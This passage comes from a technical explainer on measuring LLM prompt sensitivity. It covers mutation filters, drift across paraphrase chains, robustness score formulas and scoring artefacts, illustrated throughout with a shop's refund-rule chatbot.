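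cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A filter accepts a mutant whose similarity to the original reaches a threshold, such as 0.85.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives an example where a similarity threshold can fail. The original sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity." Human raters judged "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" to mean nearly the same. Cao used nine embedding models to compare the original with this paraphrase and with a simple negation of the original. Eight models scored the negation as closer, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight, gte-base, gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94, so a threshold of 0.85 would reject the paraphrase and keep the negation. But over a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar,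 the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases.

Similarity scores respond strongly to shared words, but reversing an instruction often takes only one changed word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly all of them. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a filter from a working system that was meant to detect rewrites that changed an instruction. It accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, when the filter's threshold was 0.60. The scores were least useful for rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" or altered a quantity, and either edit would damage the shop's refund rule.

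Frias's test sets were small and came from one project, so the rate of 56 out of 56 may not carry over to other filters. But switching to a different embedding model did not fix the problem, and neither did using a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. That model separated good rewrites from bad ones fairly well on the first test set, but only at about chance level on a second, separately written one. The strongest embedding models could tell reversals from paraphrases when both shared equally many words with the original, so embeddings partly capture the difference, but no single threshold reliably separates the two.

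Similarity scores are more likely to miss a change in meaning in long texts, because one changed word is a smaller part of the whole. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding had a similarity of 0.96 to a near-copy, and the score rose to 0.98 when one of the two was negated. System prompts are even longer, so the problem is probably worse for them. Tuning the threshold on human labels only partly helps. The best threshold in *SPARTA* (2025), 0.825, had a precision of 0.671, so about a third of the sentences it accepted were not paraphrases.

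Other filters check whether the mutant reads well. A grammar checker accepts "Offer a refund only if the order did not arrive within the last 30 days", which is grammatical and wrong, and it rejects "my kettel leaks", which is ungrammatical and just what the tester wanted. Perplexity has the same weakness. It measures how improbable a language model finds a text of N tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

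where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the ones before it. If a sentence has ten tokens with a probability of 0.25 each, its perplexity is 4. Inserting "not" with a probability of 0.05 raises it to only 4.6. A typo that turns one of the ten tokens into three, each with a probability of 0.001, raises it to about 16. A filter with a limit of 10 would keep the negation and discard the typo.

Near-duplicate removal discards any mutant that is too similar to one already in the set, since twenty mutants that differ by a comma add little. But it also removes many of the small spacing and case changes whose effect the tester may want to measure. Combining it with a similarity threshold doesn't fix the problems of either method. With gte-base, a tool that kept only mutants scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 against the original would still keep the negated polar bear sentence and drop the paraphrase.

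A more direct check is whether the correct answer has changed. Romanou and colleagues required their altered benchmark questions to keep the same expected answer and the information needed to reach it. A model judged samples of every type of change, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, all the crucial information remained.

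Tran's figures look much worse, but they come from only six input texts. A model rated formatting changes as always keeping the meaning, and word-level changes as keeping it only 74% of the time. The model compared the meaning of two texts rather than checking whether the answer to a question had changed. A question full of typos may differ slightly in meaning from the original and still have the same answer.

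Habba and colleagues had two people check 100 model-written paraphrases of instructions, and 96% kept their meaning. The failures were subtle, such as "emotional tone" in place of "sentiment", or the loss of a line telling the model that it was an expert. At a 4% error rate, a set of 20 paraphrases has a 56% chance of containing at least one bad one if errors are independent (1 − 0.96²⁰). The worst-performing wording may well be the bad paraphrase. It would help the shop to have a person apply each reworded rule to a few awkward orders, including one that arrived exactly 30 days ago.

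### How meaning drifts along a chain

Some tools mutate prompts that have already been mutated, which gives more variety than starting from the original each time. Small losses of meaning can then add up. In the invented chain below, each rule is a fair paraphrase of the one above it. In this example, the customer placed the order 40 days ago, and it arrived 12 days ago.

| Step | Refund rule | Decision under that rule |
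|---|---|---|
| Original | Offer a refund only if the order arrived within the last 30 days; otherwise decline. | Refund |
| 1 | Refund only orders that came in within the last 30 days; decline the rest. | Refund, on the likelier reading |
| 2 | Refund only orders received in the last 30 days; decline the rest. | Depends on whether the customer or the shop received it |
| 3 | Refund only orders placed in the last 30 days; decline the rest. | Decline |

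A filter that compares each mutant only with its immediate parent can miss a gradual change in meaning, even if its similarity scores are sound. Pan and colleagues built 100 versions of each prompt this way, averaging about four or five operations per version, and required a similarity of at least 0.85 between the text before and after each longer paraphrase. If every step only just met that threshold, and each moved the embedding in an unrelated direction, the similarity to the original after five steps would be about 0.85⁵ = 0.44. Pan and colleagues also compared the paraphrased passages with the originals by hand and found none that had lost the original meaning, so their short chains seem to have preserved it. A tool that skips the manual check should at least compare every mutant with the original.

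Repeated translation can change a text's meaning much more. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news item, slabs fell off a lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the car was only damaged. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000, and after 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation following an explosion. Texts translated through French lost far less of their meaning. A lower temperature and stricter instructions also slowed the loss. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably drift more slowly.

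Rewording within one language appears to preserve meaning better. According to *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), similarity to the original mostly holds after an initial drop, but repeated paraphrasing tends to settle into a cycle of two alternating versions, so twenty steps may yield only a handful of distinct wordings. Whether the remaining drift matters depends on the task. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), five rounds of rephrasing left predictions of hospital readmission stable, but assigning diagnostic codes became less accurate as fine details disappeared. The shop's refund rule is closer to diagnostic coding, since its meaning depends on a number and a verb.

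### Do the mutants resemble what customers write?

A mutated prompt may keep its meaning and still be something no customer would send. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) compared 118,098 model-written searches for a British car-sales site with 15,304 that visitors had typed. The synthetic searches averaged 17.6 words and the real ones 4.8. Nearly half of the real searches had one or two words, compared with under 1% of the synthetic ones. The nine annotators recruited for the study also wrote longer searches than real visitors did, averaging 14.3 words.

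Telling the models to write in noun phrases and fragments, as people do in web searches, made their output more like real traffic but may also have made it less accurate. Among 927 searches that every system in the study misinterpreted, a panel of models judged 37% to be unfaithful to the intended request, usually because they left out a condition such as a price limit. The share was highest, at 38% to 42%, among searches generated by prompts that asked for search-style grammar.

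The mismatch can lead to a wrong engineering decision. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the search system of the Danish national encyclopedia, where a language model can expand a query before the search runs, though this takes considerable time. More than 90% of synthetic queries appeared to need expansion, compared with 27.8% of real queries, which were shorter and often just named a topic.

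In customer service, the error can go the other way and make the bot look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 models playing the same parts. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at once and rarely pushed back when the bot made a mistake, which raised its success rate. The people were paid participants following a script, so real customers may differ even more from the simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated customers' turns and 19.9% of human ones. In *TRACER* (2026), raters found that 93.8% to 98.8% of samples from several general-purpose models lacked human imperfections such as typos and unfinished sentences. The figure was only 3.0% for a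 model trained to imitate users, so these imperfections can be reproduced.

Romanou and colleagues found that word-level noise such as typos lowered accuracy more than model-written paraphrases did. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and the worst paraphrase by 0.4. They suggest that models may cope well with paraphrases, or that a model's rewording standardises the language and so makes the question easier. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. When a model reconstructed real chat messages, their average score for sounding like a user fell from 4.07 to 2.94 out of 5. Tests that use only paraphrases could therefore make a prompt look robust without showing how it handles the messages real users write.

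It would help to start from real customers' messages, with personal data removed, but mutation cannot supply everything that real traffic contains. A customer who types "kettle broken" may want a refund, a replacement or advice. If a mutation operator shortened the original complaint this far, the message would be realistic, but "refund" would no longer be the only acceptable decision. Messages like that need their own test cases, and someone at the shop has to decide how the bot should handle them.

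## How is a robustness score calculated, and what does it leave out?

A robustness score summarises how little a system's outputs or accuracy change under meaning-preserving mutations. Many formulas exist, and the same outputs can look robust under one and fragile under another. Quirx, Serbout's tool for measuring drift under rewording, is a good worked example because its formula is short and its published results include the percentages behind each score.

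### From outputs to a single number

Quirx runs the original prompt once and keeps the output. It then runs each mutant and compares its output with the stored one in three ways: how much text the two share, how similar their embeddings are, and whether they have the same format and organisation. Using similarity thresholds (0.95 for classification tasks, 0.85 for tasks that generate text), it sorts each output into one of three classes. An equivalent output is practically the same as the original, a minor variation differs to an acceptable degree, and a deviation is a change in behaviour. The score is

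R = (E + 0.7M) / T,

where E is the number of equivalent outputs, M the number of minor variations and T the number of mutants. Deviations earn nothing.

Suppose the shop's developer runs 20 mutants of the support prompt on the leaking-kettle case and gets 15 equivalent outputs, 4 minor variations and 1 deviation. Then R = (15 + 0.7 × 4)/20 = 0.89. The sample report on Serbout's project page has the same counts but shows a score of 0.85. Weighting minor variations at 0.5 would give 0.85, so the sample may come from an earlier version of the formula, or it may only illustrate the layout. It is therefore safer to recompute Quirx scores from the counts before comparing them.

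### What six mutants can establish

Newer models have since replaced the four that Serbout tested, so the results illustrate the score but are not useful as a ranking. The test included sentiment classification, summarisation and writing database queries. Three models scored 0.80 on the database queries, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.00. Serbout concludes that Claude models were 2.5 times more robust than OpenAI's on summarisation, where the models differed most.

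That conclusion seems to rest on very few outputs. For each Claude model, 83% of the summaries were minor variations and 17% were deviations, compared with 33% and 67% for GPT-4o-mini. The protocol allows 4 to 8 mutants per prompt, and only six fits these percentages. Each Claude model therefore had 5 minor variations out of 6, which gives 0.7 × 5/6 = 0.58, and GPT-4o-mini had 2 out of 6, which gives 0.7 × 2/6 = 0.23.

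The samples are so small that the 95% Wilson intervals for the two scores, 0.31 to 0.68 and 0.07 to 0.49, overlap. If the two models were equally likely to drift, an exact test gives about a 24% chance of a gap at least this large. The factor of 2.5 also depends on using the lower-scoring OpenAI model. With GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 0.35, the factor is 1.7. Pooling both models from each company gives 10 out of 12 against 5 out of 12, a gap with about a 9% probability of arising by chance. Claude may well have been steadier on this prompt, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The calculation also treats the mutants as independent, although they all come from one prompt and each model's outputs are compared with the same original.

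Serbout attributes 50% to 67% of the summarisation failures to structural mutations, such as reordered sentences. GPT-3.5-turbo would have had three deviations and GPT-4o-mini four, so these percentages are probably based on two mutants for each model.

### The weight and the thresholds are choices

Serbout describes the 0.7 weight as heuristic, and a small change in it can reverse the ranking of two prompts. Suppose prompt A produces 12 equivalent outputs and 8 deviations, while prompt B produces 18 minor variations and 2 deviations. Prompt A scores 0.60 whatever the weight, but prompt B scores 0.63 with a weight of 0.7 and 0.54 with a weight of 0.6.

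The right weight for a minor variation depends on how much harm it does. A different greeting in the shop's message is harmless, but a decision that changes from "refund" to "decline" costs a customer money. A similarity measure could still rate that change as minor, for the same reason that similarity filters accept reversed instructions. Exact matching on the decision field avoids this.

Changing a similarity threshold can move a score even further. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi repeatedly asked models to sort the same customer feedback into themes, and measured how many themes had no counterpart in another run. They counted two theme names as a match if their cosine similarity reached 0.82. On 100 records, 55% of Claude Fable 5's themes went unmatched. For the same outputs, the unmatched share is 36% at a threshold of 0.76 and 81% at 0.90. They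 also tested a system that drew on a fixed set of themes, and it was steadier than Claude Fable 5 at every threshold, so the ranking of the two depends much less on the threshold than the percentages do.

Running more mutants doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* points out that averaging reduces the error due to particular questions, wordings and runs, but not the effect of the scoring method. A developer can show that effect by reporting the score under two or three reasonable sets of weights and thresholds.

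### Random variation can look like fragility

Suppose the bot approves the kettle refund in 90% of runs no matter how the prompt is worded. If the one run of the original prompt produces "refund", about 90% of the mutants' outputs will match it. If that run produces "decline", only about 10% will. A score based on the decision alone would be around 0.9 nine times out of ten and around 0.1 the rest of the time.

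Serbout's paper doesn't describe rerunning the original prompt, and the example code on the project page runs it only once. This matters most for summarisation, where no output from any of the four models counted as equivalent. If rerunning the original prompt would also have produced only minor variations, the highest score anyone could expect was 0.70, and Claude's 0.58 was close to that.

To separate the effect of wording from random variation, a tester can run the original prompt several times and measure how much the answers agree. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, for AI models that search the web and recommend products. They measured overlap as the number of brands on both of two lists divided by the number on at least one. Lists from the same prompt overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61 on average.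 Lists from cosmetic rewordings, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (customer relationship management software), overlapped by 0.29. That is 0.71 short of perfect overlap, but wording can't account for the whole shortfall, because reruns alone fall short by 0.39 to 0.50. Wording still seems to have a large effect, though its exact size is less certain because the reruns used 50 prompts and the rewordings started from about 20.

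Random variation is sometimes small compared with the effect of rewording a prompt. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that score progress towards an instruction from a series of images. Repeating the same call gave scores with an average standard deviation of 0.09, while paraphrasing the instruction gave 0.52. A tester can't know in advance whether random variation will be this small. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times each with settings meant to remove randomness, and accuracy still varied by up to 15%.

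Baselines matter just as much when a tester changes something other than the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without that baseline, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

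A developer who finds a failure can also rerun the test. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) took 99,099 tests in which a pair of outputs had violated the expected relation and ran each one nine more times. Only 62% failed in most of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. But rerunning did little to separate genuine failures from false alarms. About 21% of the genuine failures and 23% of the false alarms recurred every time, since a faulty comparison can make the same mistake on every run.

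### A perfect score for a wrong answer

The bot that declines every refund request, which had zero sensitivity, also gets R = 1.00. Real models can come close to this. Errica and colleagues, whose label-free sensitivity measure was described earlier, tested the Mixtral model on a task with three possible answers. With one worked example per answer in the prompt, its sensitivity was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.652. It gave nearly the same answers under 30 wordings, and about a third of those answers were wrong.

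If the correct answers are available, the simplest correction is to count a case as robust only when the output is right under every variation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this rule to test model judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, arguing that a reliably wrong judge is no more useful than an unstable one. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) instead calculates robustness only on the cases a model originally got right. This also stops a constant wrong answer from raising the score, but it makes models harder to compare, because a weak model is tested on fewer and probably easier cases.

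A tester who has no correct answers to compare against can pair each paraphrase with an edit that should change the output. *SCORE* (2026) does this for a system that answers questions about hazards. The answer should stay the same when the question is reworded and change when the question names a different hazard or place. For the shop, the edit could move the delivery date from 12 to 45 days ago, and a bot that declines every request would fail because its answer wouldn't change.

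Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turn the idea into a calculation by dividing the variance of the outputs into three shares, due to differences in meaning, wording, and randomness. Suppose the shop tests a 12-day-old order and a 45-day-old one, each in many wordings, and records 1 for "refund" and 0 for "decline". The bot grants a refund in 90% of the outputs for the newer order and 10% for the older one. The overall average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each order's average is 0.4 away from the overall average, so the variance due to meaning is 0.4² = 0.16, or 64% of the total.

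The remaining 36% of the variance can come from wording or randomness. If each wording always leads to the same decision, it all comes from wording, and the developer should find the wordings that fail. If every wording leads to the wrong decision in one run out of ten, it all comes from randomness, and rewriting the prompt to handle odd phrasing probably won't help. Even if all the variance came from meaning, the bot could still be wrong, because a bot that got every decision backwards would also respond strongly to meaning and not at all to wording.

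### Measures based on accuracy

With correct answers, the developer can also calculate the accuracy aₖ under each wording k and report

worst case = min aₖ  and  spread = max aₖ − min aₖ.

Suppose five wordings of the support prompt have accuracies of 90%, 90%, 89%, 91% and 60%. The mean is 84%, which isn't close to any of the five. The 31-point spread and the 60% worst case both show that something is badly wrong with one wording. The developer should first check that this wording kept the refund rule intact. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports the mean, best and worst results, which makes a single bad wording visible.

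The spread can be large even on simple tasks. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten small models with four wordings each. On sentiment classification, the spread was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, a model almost twice as large. Across the ten models, size predicted spread poorly.

The spread also grows with the number of wordings, because a new wording can widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores but never narrow it. Random variation adds to the spread too. If the bot has a 0.9 probability of passing each of 50 cases on every run, whatever the wording, five wordings will show an average spread of about 10 points and 20 wordings about 16. Spreads are therefore comparable only when they come from the same number of wordings and cases. A developer can run the original prompt once for each wording to see how large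 a spread arises by chance.

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual decisions change. Suppose two wordings are each right on 80 of 100 cases but never err on the same case. The spread in accuracy is zero, yet the wordings disagree on 40 cases. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi found this pattern when they shuffled the answer options in a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Two older models, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct, averaged about 35% accuracy, with a standard deviation below half a point across the shuffled versions. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on 61% of the questions, and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 31%.

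### Measures that follow each case

Measures calculated separately for each case detect these changes. The simplest, used in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), is the share of prompt wordings that lead to the most common answer. If the model approves the kettle refund under 18 of 20 wordings, the share is 0.90.

PromptSensiScore, from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, uses correctness instead. It takes every pair of wordings and finds the average difference between their scores, where a correct output scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If k of n wordings are correct, the value for that case is

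S = k(n − k) / [n(n − 1)/2],

and the final score is the average over all cases. For the kettle case it is 18 × 2/190 = 0.19. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard an average below 0.1 as highly robust. However, a bot that is randomly wrong in one run out of ten averages 0.18 with no wording effect at all, so this rule of thumb needs a baseline too. The measure also treats all wrong answers alike. A bot that switched from one wrong category to another would appear perfectly stable.

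Errica and colleagues define sensitivity using entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a task with C possible answers,

sensitivity = −Σ p𝒸 ln p𝒸 / ln C,

where p𝒸 is the average probability of answer c over all the rewordings. The result is 0 if every wording gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. With 90% "refund" and 10% "decline", it is already 0.47.

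The same 20 outputs therefore produce values of 0.90, 0.19 and 0.47, depending on the formula, and a higher number means more robust in the first case and less robust in the other two:

| Measure | 18 of 20 wordings correctly give "refund" | All 20 wrongly give "decline" | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 0.90 | 1.00 | No |
| PromptSensiScore | 0.19 | 0 | Yes |
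| Sensitivity | 0.47 | 0 | No |

None of them penalises the bot that is wrong every time, not even PromptSensiScore, which uses the correct answers only to look for changes.

Errica and colleagues pair sensitivity with a measure they call consistency, which has a narrower meaning than the everyday word. It compares two cases that should have the same answer:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p𝒸 − q𝒸|,

where p𝒸 and q𝒸 are the average probabilities of answer c for the two cases. Suppose a customer with a torn jacket is also due a refund but gets one under only half the wordings. The kettle case gets one under 90%, so the consistency of the pair is 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6.

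Sensitivity and consistency are meant to be used together for debugging. When both are high, Errica and colleagues suspect that rewording causes similar mistakes across cases, and they recommend working on the prompt. When consistency is low, the same rewording causes different mistakes in different cases, which may mean the problem is in the model. The formula only partly supports this reading, because it averages over the wordings before comparing the cases. If the kettle case fails only under one wording and the jacket case only under another, their averages are identical and their consistency is 1, even though no single fault in the wording explains both failures.

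### Which measure suits which decision?

The shop will deploy only one version of its system prompt, so the average accuracy over twenty versions doesn't measure what customers will get. To choose between two versions, the developer needs the accuracy of each on the same cases. If people will keep editing the prompt without a full retest, the lowest accuracy among the versions shows how far a harmless-looking edit could lower performance.

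The shop can't control how customers word their messages. To estimate how many of the bot's decisions will be wrong, the developer can average its accuracy across the kinds of phrasing customers use, weighting each kind by how often it occurs. That average can hide poor results for some customers, such as those who write in fragments, so the developer should also check the lowest accuracy among the common kinds of phrasing.

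| Decision | Suitable measure | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two system prompts to deploy | Accuracy of each on the same cases | Whether the gap exceeds the variation between reruns |
| Whether colleagues can safely reword the prompt | Worst case and spread | Whether the worst wording kept its meaning |
| Whether the bot copes with customers' phrasing | Average accuracy weighted by real traffic, and the worst common kind | How customers actually write |
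| Which cases to investigate | PromptSensiScore or sensitivity for each case | How often the original prompt disagrees with itself |
| Whether to pay for labelled answers | Sensitivity, with edits that should change the answer | Whether the bot gives everyone the same answer |

Quirx is most useful when a developer has a prompt, no labelled answers and only a few minutes for testing. Serbout reports that testing eight mutants on four models takes two to three minutes and costs under $0.50 per prompt. At that price, the developer could also run the original prompt eight times to measure how much of the drift occurs without any change in wording.

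## Does prompt sensitivity lie in the model or in the scoring?

When rewording a prompt lowers a test score, the model may have given a different answer, or the same answer in a form the scorer does not recognise. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported sensitivity comes from each. A developer who mistakes one for the other may rewrite a sound prompt or loosen an assertion that was catching real errors.

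### The 76-point result

The best-known figure for prompt sensitivity comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitals in a label like "Passage", the colon after it, or the spacing between fields. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between two formats.

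Most differences were much smaller. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The study tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites earlier work that also found a large gap in a chat model, with 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

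Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability ranking, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers and treats the most probable one as the model's choice. This method does not use a written reply, so odd phrasing cannot lower the score. When they also checked whether the written output began with the expected answer, the spreads were even larger. The choice of scorer therefore affected the size of the spread, but strict text matching cannot explain the 76 points.

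### How a correct answer can count as wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On five of the benchmarks, they compared a conventional automatic scorer with a model judge that received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply.

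One benchmark, NarrativeQA, asks questions about stories and scores a reply by the words it shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". Half of the reply's words appear in the reference (precision), and half of the reference's words appear in the reply (recall), so the score is

F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

If another template leads the model to write "50 years", the score is 1. The score has doubled, but the answer is the same.

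The conventional scoring method for the multiple-choice benchmarks was probability ranking, which can fail in another way. One template requires the reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format will probably begin with "I", so the letters A to D all have tiny probabilities as the first token. If the scorer compares those first-token probabilities, the highest-ranked letter may have little relation to the option the model would have gone on to name. This could explain why Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 90%.

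The standard deviation of that accuracy across the 12 templates was 0.28 with probability ranking and 0.005 with the judge. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017. For an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge also reduced the standard deviation, from 0.14 to 0.02.

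Hua and colleagues also measured whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings were identical, and 0 means that one template's ranking did not help predict another's.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scorer | Rank correlation, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
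| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the judge made almost no difference because the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions. Scoring code can therefore be as steady as a judge if it accepts the forms a correct answer can take.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, however, switching from probability ranking to a judge changes more than the scoring, because the model must also write out a complete answer. Some of the improvement could come from that.

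### Could a lenient judge hide real differences?

A judge that accepts too much would also make scores look steady. Suppose a wording has a true accuracy of a, and the judge fails a share f of the correct answers (false alarms) and passes a share m of the wrong ones (misses). The measured accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m.

If a judge passes a fraction f of wrong answers and fails a fraction m of correct ones, and both rates are the same for two wordings, the measured accuracy gap between the wordings is (1 − f − m) times the true gap. For example, if the true accuracies are 90% and 80%, a judge that passes half the wrong answers and all the correct ones gives scores of 95% and 90%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 5.

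Exact matching can have the opposite effect, because the share of correct answers it rejects often depends on the prompt's wording. Suppose two wordings both have a true accuracy of 90%, but the matcher rejects 2% of correct answers under one and 40% under the other. The measured accuracies will be 88% and 54%, a 34-point gap caused entirely by the scoring.

The judge's leniency cannot explain most of what Hua and colleagues found. The judge would have to pass about 97% of wrong answers to shrink a true gap of 65 points to 2. Three students graded 600 of Gemma-2's replies on ARC-Challenge, and the judge's agreement with their majority verdict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.98 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.92 over all six benchmarks and lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students agreed with one another only slightly better.

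A lenient judge is more dangerous when the form of the output matters. Hua and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore everything except the final answer. Such a judge would pass a refund decision with a friendly sentence in front of the JSON, even though the shop's software cannot read that reply. On a knowledge benchmark, by contrast, rejecting a reply because of an extra sentence is a scoring error.

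### Evidence that answers do change

The students' grades also show sensitivity that the scorer did not create. They gave all 12 replies the same verdict on 73% of the questions, but on the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the verdict changed on about one question in seven, even though average accuracy barely moved. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed on nearly half. The models always chose the most probable token, so sampling probably accounts for little of this variation.

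Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two sizes of Llama-3.1, and scored the answers by probability ranking. The gap between the best and worst character was 16 to 29 points on MMLU, but only 2 to 10 points on ARC-Challenge.

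OpenAI's service did not provide the GPT-4o probabilities that the scorer needed, so Su and colleagues graded the model's written replies. Their original text filter could not parse these replies, so they wrote another, which looks for a letter from A to D at the start of the reply or after a word such as "answer". Accuracy ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign. It was 49% with a colon and between 61% and 79% with the other 28 characters, so most of the 46-point spread comes from two characters. They do not report having a judge or people grade the replies, so GPT-4o may have chosen wrong options after a question mark, or it may have replied in a form that the filter missed.

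Few developers would separate examples with a question mark. A newline is more common, and with it both Llama models scored within a point of what they scored with the best character on MMLU, but Gemma-2 scored 6 points lower than with the best character and Qwen2.5 scored 13 points lower.

Other results in the study suggest that the separator affects how a model reads the prompt. Telling Qwen2.5 which character separated the examples raised its average MMLU accuracy from 50% to 64%. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up one entry in a list, a simpler task, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Su and colleagues removed parts of the input to measure their influence, and found that the relevant entry had 25% more influence when the separator was a newline than when it was a space.

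The evidence from medicine is weaker. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5, Llama3 and BioBERT, on 100 medical exam questions reworded by replacing medical terms with synonyms or restructuring sentences. According to the abstract, models "often break down under syntactic reordering", but the measured drops were only about 2 to 8 points. The study measured how similar replies were to a reference answer, the share of valid replies, and the share that followed the format instructions.

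One of Alkaeed's examples shows why the similarity scores are hard to interpret. After a change in the prompt's vocabulary, the model gave the same correct diagnosis with different field names and a different explanation, and its similarity score fell from 0.97 to 0.75. A reply with the wrong diagnosis scored 0.67, only 0.08 lower. Some substitutions also changed the meaning of the question, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can miss clinically important details such as negation.

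### Looking for causes inside the model

Each layer of a model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. If prompt sensitivity came only from scoring, prompts with the same meaning should produce similar hidden states. Liu and Chu (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* by comparing hidden states for 12 templates with the same meaning, using models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones.

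They connect this distance to the output with an approximate upper bound,

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖,

where Δ log p is the difference in the log-probability of the correct next token, Δh is the difference between the hidden states, and g measures how strongly that log-probability responds to small changes in the hidden state. A high bound allows a large difference in output but does not cause one, and the approximation is reliable only when Δh is small. An intervention provides better evidence. When Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity consistently fell.

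Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, instead measured how combinations of words affect the answer. In the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, the joint effect of the two words is

I = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds of the correct next token when the model can see only the words in brackets. If the four values are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, then I = 1.5, so most of the effect comes from the words appearing together.

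Across 50 open models, small formatting changes often reversed or greatly altered the largest of these effects, even when the model's answer stayed the same. Models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than their base versions, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Adding one worked example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity considerably.

Both studies examine the probability of the next token, which is also the kind of quantity that probability ranking uses. They help explain why probability-ranking scores change with the template, but a change in next-token probability does not necessarily change the complete reply. Liu and Chu also found that, in most of their models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the correct token's score than the question did. Some of the template's effect may be harmless, because a template can determine whether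 the reply should start with a letter or a sentence.

### Grading the same outputs three ways

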